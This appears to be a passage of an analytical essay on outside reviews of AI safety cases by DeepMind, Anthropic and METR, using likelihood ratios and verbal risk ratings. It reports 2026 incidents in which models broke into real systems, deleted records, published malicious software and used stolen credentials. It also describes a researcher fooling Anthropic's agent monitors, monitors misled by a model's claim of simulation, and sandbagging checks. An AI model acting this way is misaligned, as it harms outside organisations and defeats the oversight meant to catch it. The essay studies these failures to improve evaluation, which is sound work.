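The tests supported narrow claims about what the model did in them better than claims about what it could do in real use. Only two of the five stealth tests gave much support. They measured whether a model could cover its tracks and whether it could get forbidden content past a monitor. A model could fail a third test through bad planning rather than a lack of stealth. Nine of the 11 awareness tests required much the same thing of the model, so the reviewers counted only about three distinct tests. Most of the 11 also took place in a single session, so they could miss what a model might learn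 about its position over weeks of use.

A likelihood ratio is the natural way to quantify such evidence. It is the probability of the result if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose a model without situational awareness fails each test 95% of the time, while a model with it fails half the time, perhaps because it handles the tools badly. Each failure then multiplies the odds that the model lacks situational awareness by 1.9. Starting from even odds, 11 independent failures would make a lack of awareness 99.9% likely. If the 11 tests provide only as much evidence as three independent ones, the figure is 87%. If an aware model would also fail 80% of the time rather than half, the figure for three tests drops to 63%.

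The reviewers declined to publish such figures for similar reasons. The probabilities would have been highly subjective, and the tests overlapped. More precise arithmetic also would not have settled the main disagreement, which was about whether the tests measured the right ability and whether the results would carry over to real use.

This was a reasonable decision, but using words instead of numbers also let the reviewers be inconsistent. In one part of the review, they treat two of the stealth tests as weak evidence that the model lacks stealth, because other explanations fit the results almost as well. In another part, they treat the same two tests as weak evidence against that claim. Even a rough likelihood ratio would have forced them to choose, because it would have to be above one in the first case and below one in the second.

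The reviewers also didn't assess overall confidence in the safety case. Like Bloomfield and Rushby, they think such an assessment is most useful once an argument is logically sound and its defeaters have answers, and they judged that DeepMind's had not reached that stage. They recommended that DeepMind at least identify the parts it considers weakest.

### Three counter-cases

Finally, the reviewers combined their objections into three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that a safety case fails to justify its conclusion. A counter-case doesn't have to show that the harm will happen, and the reviewers didn't try to show that.

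The first was that DeepMind's tests could not show that the model lacked the two abilities. A model might have an ability and not use it, and nobody examined the model's internals to check. The reviewers added that systems able to cause severe harm often have to meet failure rates of about one in a billion, and that no known method can establish such a rate by testing behaviour alone. Littlewood, Strigini, Butler and Finelli gave good reasons to believe the claim about testing. But DeepMind had not claimed so low a rate, and the reviewers did not say what rate the model should have to meet.

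The second counter-case concerned human oversight. Besides the problems with the comparison to employees, the reviewers pointed out that AI models may help write the monitors and tests that later check AI models. In that case, oversight is no longer an independent safeguard.

In the third, they argued that testing the finished product is not enough. DeepMind would also have to control changes to the model, protect the test software from interference, and give someone the authority to stop a release despite commercial pressure. Feakins and colleagues make a similar criticism of AI safety cases in general. Aircraft engines are safe because of decisions engineers make throughout development, and the tests before release are only one part of the safety argument.

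### Research paper or deployment decision

The reviewers judged the safety case by the standard they would apply to a decision to deploy a potentially dangerous system. They admitted they didn't know whether the company had used the safety case to make such a decision. The Gemini 2.5 Pro model card cited the paper, but in September 2025, Google DeepMind described its capability levels for misalignment as exploratory and "for illustration only". If the paper was only meant to propose a new kind of argument, several of the reviewers' complaints would be too harsh, because a research paper of that kind doesn't need a full list of hazards or a numerical risk target.

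But the company kept using the argument. Before the release of Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, outside testers found that the model had a substantial tendency to deceive strategically in certain limited circumstances. Google replied that severe harm was very unlikely because the model lacked enough stealth and situational awareness. The model had passed one of four stealth tests and three of 11 situational awareness tests. Google still had no formal criteria for deciding whether such results made the risk acceptable, but it used them to dismiss the testers' finding before releasing the model.

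The argument has since gained a more formal role. In its framework of 17 April 2026, Google DeepMind made stealth and situational awareness a "tracked capability level". A model that reaches none of the framework's levels counts as an acceptable risk. If a model reaches this one, the company has to judge that its safeguards are good enough or that the model is very unlikely to have the tendencies that would make it dangerous. That assessment may never happen if the tests wrongly place the model below the level. The company's reviews of safety cases wouldn't necessarily catch the error either, because Google DeepMind (2025) said they happen before a launch if a model has reached a critical level. The reviewers' strict standard was debatable for a paper published in May 2025, but it suits the way the company now uses the argument.

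### What the reviewers could not see

The reviewers worked from public documents, so they couldn't always tell whether DeepMind had failed to do something or had not published it. The company may have had detailed threat models or records of how well its monitors worked. That possibility doesn't strengthen the published argument, since readers can't rely on evidence they haven't seen, but it does limit what they can conclude from the review about the company's actual precautions.

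The reviewers also did not test any model. Their suggestion that memory and instructions could supply some of the missing situational awareness is plausible but remains a hypothesis. DeepMind could check it by repeating the tests with the memory, tools and instructions the model has in ordinary use.

Some of the criticism was out of date by the time it appeared. The reviewers complained that DeepMind had taken no measures against deliberate underperformance, but Google had already run automatic checks for it on Gemini 3 Pro and read some of the transcripts. Staff found several cases in which the model identified its environment as artificial, but none in which it deliberately did badly. The review doesn't mention these checks, which answer part of the complaint, though they would not necessarily catch a model that hid its reasons.

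This delay is a problem for any review of this kind. DeepMind had expected its conclusion to hold for immediate successors within four months, but the review came out about 11 months after the paper. By then, DeepMind had released Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It had also given outsiders less to examine. In *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, Mowshowitz noted that DeepMind reported gains in its misalignment tests for Gemini 3.1 Pro without giving details.

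Bloomfield co-developed the method he was helping to apply, so the team's conclusion that such reviews are valuable deserves some caution. Nobody has given the same safety case to a second team, so it is unclear how many of the 20 defeaters another group would find or how many more it would add. Still, readers can check most of the main objections themselves, for example by confirming that the CrowdStrike outage happened and that "deployment Y" doesn't name a specific deployment.

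The review fits one of the three meanings of "validate", in which experts look for faults and the developer deals with them. It completed only the first half of that process, because it was a single round of criticism. It did not establish that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous, and it put no upper limit on the probability of severe harm. DeepMind could make some of the repairs easily, such as naming the deployment and limiting the claim to scheming. It would need new experiments to show that its oversight would catch a model with less than exceptional stealth.

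## Outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

The reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case worked only from public documents. METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk assessments since 2025 and has usually seen private material as well, although Anthropic kept some control over what METR could publish. METR has generally agreed that the risk was as small as Anthropic said, but not always because of Anthropic's arguments.

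### Eight claims, rated in words

In August 2026, Anthropic published its *Risk Report*, a 186-page assessment of catastrophic risks from its models. It covers misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. The misalignment argument is the most formal of the three. It has eight numbered claims and focuses on two models, Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased one called Model 2.

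| Claim | What it is about | Anthropic's rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The models have strong covert capabilities | Unlikely |
| 2 | Expected harm from known misalignment | Low |
| 3 | The models have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has found | Very unlikely |
| 4 | Expected harm from severe misalignment that nobody has found and that depends on context | Low |
| 5 | Safeguards mitigate catastrophic harm from the misalignment in claims 2 and 4 | Likely |
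| 6 | Safeguards mitigate catastrophic harm from the misalignment in claim 3 | Somewhat likely |
| 7 | Threat modelling | Sufficient |
| 8 | Risk from misalignment that somebody engineered deliberately | Low |

Pervasive misalignment affects a model's behaviour across situations, while context-dependent misalignment appears only in some. A model with covert capabilities can do harmful things without anyone noticing. The safeguards include monitoring, limits on what the models can access, and human review of their work.

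Claims 3 and 6 can be treated as two steps in a failure sequence, in which a model is pervasively misaligned and its attempt to cause a catastrophe gets past the safeguards. If a reader takes "very unlikely" to mean a 1–5% chance of such misalignment and "somewhat likely" to mean a 55–75% chance that the safeguards stop the attempt, the chance of both steps happening is between 0.25% and 2.25%, assuming that such a model would make the attempt. The highest figure is nine times the lowest, and both are consistent with Anthropic's wording.

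Claims 2 and 4 are harder to combine with the others because they rate expected harm, which is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. "Low" expected harm could mean a small chance of a disaster or a high chance of a minor harm, so a reader can't add it to the probability from claims 3 and 6 to get a total.

Claim 1 supports the claims about safeguards, since a model that can act unnoticed is harder to stop. If the models are better at acting unnoticed than Anthropic thinks, its ratings for claims 5 and 6 are probably too favourable as well. Claim 7 covers dangers Anthropic has not listed, so the overall rating depends on it as heavily as the database panel's total depended on a complete list.

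The argument for claim 3 is the clearest example of how Anthropic combines evidence. It has four parts:

- Experience with earlier Anthropic models makes hidden, pervasive misalignment "unlikely".
- Experience with training processes that staff deliberately designed to be adversarial makes it "somewhat unlikely".
- It is "somewhat unlikely" that the training these particular models received produced it.
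- It is "unlikely" given the results of Anthropic's alignment assessment, its examination of the finished models.

The combined rating, "very unlikely", is stronger than any of the four individual ratings, which is reasonable if the four lines of evidence are independent. If a reader starts from even odds and takes "unlikely" to mean 20% and "somewhat unlikely" to mean 35%, four independent lines of evidence with these ratings bring the probability down to about 1.8%. If all four depend on the same observations, they don't support a probability below 20%.

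Anthropic accepts that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. If they do, the reassuring record of earlier models and the assessment of the new ones are both weaker evidence.

Under claim 5, Anthropic also rates different kinds of harm separately. It considers its safeguards "likely" to mitigate harm from models its own staff use, including "diffuse sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does slightly worse work across many tasks. For models customers use, it considers mitigation only "somewhat likely", but thinks catastrophic harm is less likely to arise there. These separate ratings are more useful to a reviewer than the overall "likely", because they show where Anthropic relies most on its safeguards.

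The assessment also includes a review by Claude. This is an easy way to catch small mistakes, but it isn't independent, because the assessment is about whether Claude models can be trusted.

### From "very low" to "low"

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) rated the risk from the company's models "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic still rated it very low in February 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the August assessment, which covered the period to 15 July, raised the rating to low.

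The ratings are for different models, so the change doesn't mean that Anthropic found a new danger in an old model. The pilot covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the February assessment covered models up to Opus 4.6, and the August one added much more capable models. The claims also differ slightly, since Bowman and colleagues asked whether a model's actions would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe, while the August claims mostly concern catastrophic harm itself.

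Anthropic said that its evidence could still plausibly support "very low". A probability and a range would show readers how close the choice of label was. If "very low" means less than 1% and "low" means 1–5%, an estimate of 1% with a range from 0.3% to 3% is consistent with both labels. Without numbers, a small change in the estimate can look like a big change in the risk if the label changes, and readers can miss a big change if the label stays the same.

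Anthropic listed four ways its assessment might be too favourable. Its models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes. Their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as the models grow. They might recognise tests more often than it thinks. Context-dependent misalignment might be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. All four become harder to dismiss as models improve, so they are good reasons to choose the higher of two plausible ratings.

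Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, praised Anthropic for disclosing alarming facts it could have kept to itself, but complained that it conceded objections without changing its conclusions. Under Assurance 2.0, a developer would have to show that each doubt it accepts is small enough, which a list of limitations doesn't do by itself.

### Accepting the conclusion on other evidence

METR's first review accompanied the pilot assessment of October 2025. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic also claimed that its conclusion would hold for future models within a specified scope. METR saw redacted and unredacted drafts and other material, and agreed with the rating.

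Anthropic (2025) asked METR whether the redactions in the public version were appropriate, which gave readers some assurance that the company had not removed the weak parts of its argument. Most of the evidence was from before 20 August, so it was about ten weeks old when the assessment and the review appeared.

The second review, in March 2026, covered a separate assessment of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had planned to publish the assessment shortly after releasing the model, so METR's review could not inform the release decision. METR had good access to material for the review. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) lists what it received for that previous review, including five passages missing from the public version, a draft of Anthropic's internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions.

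Anthropic revised its assessment during the review process, so METR (2026) published two reviews, one of the 11 February version and one of the 3 March version, with an appendix on the differences. In its review of the later version, *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR found the evidence generally clear but wanted more analysis in places. It accepted that the risk was very low, and its confidence had grown partly because the public had used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident.

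How much evidence those weeks provide depends on how likely the failure was to become visible in that time. If a badly misaligned model would have had a 50% chance of causing a major, visible incident, the absence of one would halve the odds that Opus 4.6 was such a model. Sabotage is meant to go unnoticed, so a saboteur might have had only a 2% chance of causing a visible incident. In that case, the absence of one would lower the odds that Opus 4.6 was a saboteur by 2%.

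METR's third review, published on 8 May (METR, 2026), was the most critical. It covered the claim that Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR, which again used some non-public material, concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported the claim.

Much of Anthropic's case came from a survey of staff who used the model. METR thought the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse and the questions were poorly framed. Its earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys. In addition, Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

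The sample size is the easiest of these problems to quantify. If 20 people are surveyed and none says that a model can automate their work, the share of all staff who would say so could still be as high as 14% (at 95% confidence). A larger survey would narrow that range, but it would still measure opinions, and the respondents could all be wrong for the same reason, for example because none of them has tried to automate a whole research project.

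METR also found a failure sequence that Anthropic had missed. Anthropic had considered whether a model could fully automate research, but not whether AI could greatly speed up research before then. Rapid progress with people still in charge could also lead to dangerous models before anyone had prepared for them.

METR said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had relied on Anthropic's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence from after the release, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

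That is a reasonable way to reach a view about Opus 4.6. But if a reviewer rejects the developer's argument and still accepts its conclusion, the conclusion rests on the reviewer's own argument, which nobody has reviewed. Anthropic also didn't have the evidence METR later relied on when it released the model. If Anthropic wrote an equally weak argument for a more dangerous model, such evidence could arrive too late to prevent harm.

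As in March, Anthropic planned to revise its text, and METR wrote an updated review. METR advised readers to prefer its original review, which covered the text Anthropic first submitted. This is good practice, because a corrected report no longer shows how many mistakes the company made without outside help.

### METR's own risk report

When METR reviews a developer's argument, it is limited to the questions the developer chose. In May 2026, METR published its own assessment, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers 16 February to 16 March and examines AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. The report assesses the risk of a "rogue deployment", in which agents operate outside their developer's control. METR said that, except where the report noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

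As part of this work, a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving model to test the software that monitors the company's agents for severe misbehaviour. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort (METR, 2026). If the monitors had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming, they would have caught the plan almost immediately. METR concluded that doing the same would be very hard for the models of the time.

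The test is better evidence than a verbal rating of the monitors because a researcher tried to beat them and succeeded. The reassuring part is less certain because it assumes that a model has to write out a recognisable plan and that a monitor reading the plan will identify it correctly. A skilled researcher may also be a poor stand-in for a model, which might fail at things the researcher found easy and find methods the researcher overlooked.

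METR's report gave no probabilities, so a regulator can't compare its description of the danger with a limit on acceptable risk, and METR can't later show that its judgement was well calibrated. But one researcher's success doesn't yield a failure rate, and nobody has a record of rogue deployments from which to calculate one, so a figure such as 0.3% would have looked more certain than it was.

METR could still have estimated probabilities for smaller questions that can be tested. For example, it could have estimated the chance that a second researcher would get past the improved monitors within a week, and then run the test. Comparing a series of such forecasts with the results would show how far to trust METR's judgement about monitoring, though not about catastrophe.

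### Two reviews of the August assessment

On 20 October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which covers the eight claims about misalignment. The reviewers describe it as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the assessment, and the company had the right to redact any part of the review or veto it entirely.

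Anthropic redacted nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues made only minor changes after its feedback, none to their conclusions. But if a company can veto critical reviews, the published ones will look favourable on average even if every reviewer is honest. Readers would need to know how many reviews the company commissioned as well as how many were published.

Working from a single document also limits what reviewers can check. They can judge whether the four arguments for claim 3 justify "very unlikely", but not whether Anthropic left out an unfavorable test result or whether a safeguard works as described.

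METR's review of the section on automated research, published on 5 November, was part of a much deeper investigation. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with data on training, computing power and unreleased models. METR also interviewed about 15 employees. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July had been low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

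The two findings are compatible because the threshold is below the dangerous level. But the company gets time to prepare only if somebody notices when a model crosses the threshold. If the models had already crossed it in July, Anthropic had less safety margin than it believed.

The investigation also measured how much faster Anthropic was improving its models, which is relevant to the danger METR had found missing in May. Progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before on Anthropic's index of benchmark scores (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration in October 2026 to AI. People still ran the research and used the models mainly as assistants, so the research was partially automated, a case Anthropic had ignored in its February assessment.

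This doesn't prove the February conclusion wrong, because that conclusion was about Opus 4.6. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other factors probably mattered more than AI in late 2025. He adds that the estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included. METR also warned that the index covers tasks whose results are easy to check, so it may overstate progress on other work.

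Staff gave much higher figures. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal polls, users of Anthropic's best internal model said AI made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people had answered with little effort and because one person's productivity is different from a company's rate of progress. A programmer who writes code 12 times faster may still wait weeks for a training run. The gap between the staff figures and the lower ones supports METR's complaint in May about using staff surveys to judge risk.

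METR's estimate was higher than the 1.7 times Anthropic had published earlier, because METR's access let it include new models that the company had not released. By the end of October, Anthropic had finished training two more models after Model 2, so the review of the July models was out of date when it appeared. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who thought after reading the investigation that Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its policy.

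Readers who doubt METR's conclusions cannot work through the reasoning behind them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative about risk. METR could still publish its main conclusions freely and say which of them depended on redacted material, which is better than giving Anthropic a veto over them.

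ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing what drives the acceleration would show other developers how to go faster and so increase the risks that worry METR. The argument is serious, although it also suits the company commercially. Anthropic could make METR's work easier to check by letting a second group of reviewers see the same evidence and publish its own conclusions.

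### What the 2026 incidents contradict

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of real organisations during tests. It had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, and it later found a fourth. In each, a model was asked to find a hidden piece of information in a fictional company's systems and was told it had no internet access. But the test environment was misconfigured, so the model could reach the real internet.

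| Model | What happened |
|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with a name like the fictional target's, copied user data and deleted records |
| Internal research model | Broke into outside accounts, then stopped when it realised they were real |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, and used stolen credentials to enter a company's database |

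These four incidents did not refute Anthropic's claims or discredit METR. The claims were about catastrophic harm, and none of the incidents was a catastrophe. The pilot assessment covered Opus 4 and 4.1, which were not involved, and the May review concerned automated research, which is a different failure.

Two of the reviewed assessments did cover models in the table. The March review was about Opus 4.6, and the August assessment was mainly about Mythos 5 and Model 2. The incidents weaken some of the evidence behind the assessments' conclusions but don't contradict those conclusions.

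METR's confidence in March came partly from weeks of public use of Opus 4.6 without a major incident. Neither METR nor Anthropic knew then that the fourth incident had happened in January, in a private test of an early version. The claim about public use was still true, but a lack of known incidents is good evidence only if somebody has looked for them thoroughly. Anthropic's first search, in July, also missed the January incident.

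The incidents raise more questions about the August claims. In its later study of the incidents, Anthropic admits that its pre-release audits, which are part of the evidence for claim 3, had not led it to expect misalignment this severe. The company had never tested a model on an exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs that it was simulated with signs that it was real.

Anthropic regards the incidents as worse examples of two faults it already knew about, recklessness and biased reasoning, which would place them under claim 2, on known misalignment. But they also resemble the context-dependent misalignment in claim 4, since the most severe behaviour appeared only in unusual conditions that nobody had tested. Either way, Anthropic says the incidents changed its view of how severe the consequences of these faults can be, so a reviewer should ask it to justify "low" again.

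The figures also show why a rating has to be conditional on the model's situation. The first three incidents involved six of 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500. But when Anthropic simulated the conditions of the Mythos 5 incident, that model was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models were willing to about 30% of the time. A panel that used the overall rate for the step "model attacks a real target, given an open connection and no permitted solution" would underestimate the risk from Mythos 5 by a factor of almost 19,000.

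The tests were deliberately run without the protections on customers' models, so the incidents aren't evidence that those protections fail. Anthropic found that its newest blocking monitors reliably caught such behaviour, and that one existing set of filters would have stopped the three incidents it studied. But another kind of monitor would have missed Mythos 5's attack because it accepted the model's claim that everything was simulated. The database agent and its checker had the same problem.

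The incidents barely affect Claim 1, because none of the models tried to hide what it had done. But the DeepMind reviewers had argued that a model may not need great stealth to cause harm, and the fourth incident went unnoticed for about seven months even without any attempt to hide it.

Anthropic also had to correct its own explanation. In July it said the models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. After a fuller analysis, it concluded that the models had tended to interpret the evidence in whatever way let them continue. Making it clearer to Mythos 5 that the environment was real barely changed its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. A reviewer who had seen only the July account would have assessed the risk from a mistaken belief and missed the worse problem, which was how the model treated evidence that the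 belief was wrong.

In a fifth case, the UK's AI Security Institute reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of its tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the testers had given the model internet access on purpose, so a configuration error can't explain this case.

### Evaluators inside the company

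In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators, and in October the company announced how this would work. Jurkovic and colleagues said they had started their review before the announcement and did not have the access it describes. They expected different terms for future reviews. McCandlish also described METR's investigation of research speed as separate from the new scheme.

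Someone reviewing a document sees the evidence its authors chose to include. An evaluator inside the company can also look for evidence the authors left out or didn't know about. Events in 2026 suggest three ways this could help.

The most basic check is whether a safeguard is switched on. The Next Web reports that the filters meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping with biological weapons did not run on contractors' conversations between May 2025 and April 2026. Reviewers who read that the company used such filters would have had no reason to doubt it. An evaluator with access to the system's logs could have asked which conversations the filters covered.

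Evaluators can also ask for raw records. Anthropic discovered the fourth incident while gathering transcripts for METR, which had agreed to investigate the other three. METR had not yet found anything, but Anthropic noticed records its own search had missed because it had to hand over a complete set. The investigation agreement gives METR access to transcripts from outside the incident period and permits employees to share confidential information.

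Evaluators can also learn about models before the public does. METR measured a greater acceleration when it included unreleased models, which a developer uses for its own research. With enough notice, an evaluator could object before the developer's staff start relying on a new model, which METR could not do for Opus 4.6.

Even with greater access, outside evaluators would have too many transcripts to read themselves. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts. An automatic scan flagged 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed those. A person reading 50 a day would need about 500 years to read the flagged transcripts alone. Outside evaluators would also have to rely on AI for most of the reading, and if they use Claude, it may miss the same behaviour in the transcripts that it fails to recognise in itself.

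Choosing transcripts at random wouldn't help much. Seven runs in 481 million is about 1 in 69 million, so a random sample of 10,000 would almost certainly contain none of them. Evaluators have to decide what to look for, so they again face the difficulty of listing failures in advance. Anthropic's second search worked because the company knew by then to look for an unintended internet connection.

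The developer can still limit what evaluators tell the public. METR had 11 weeks of access but could not publish most of the evidence it found most useful, and it did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models. An evaluator who depends on the company's permission to stay may also hesitate to criticise it. Fixed terms that the company can't end early would reduce that pressure, as would a right to report serious concerns to a regulator without first asking the company.
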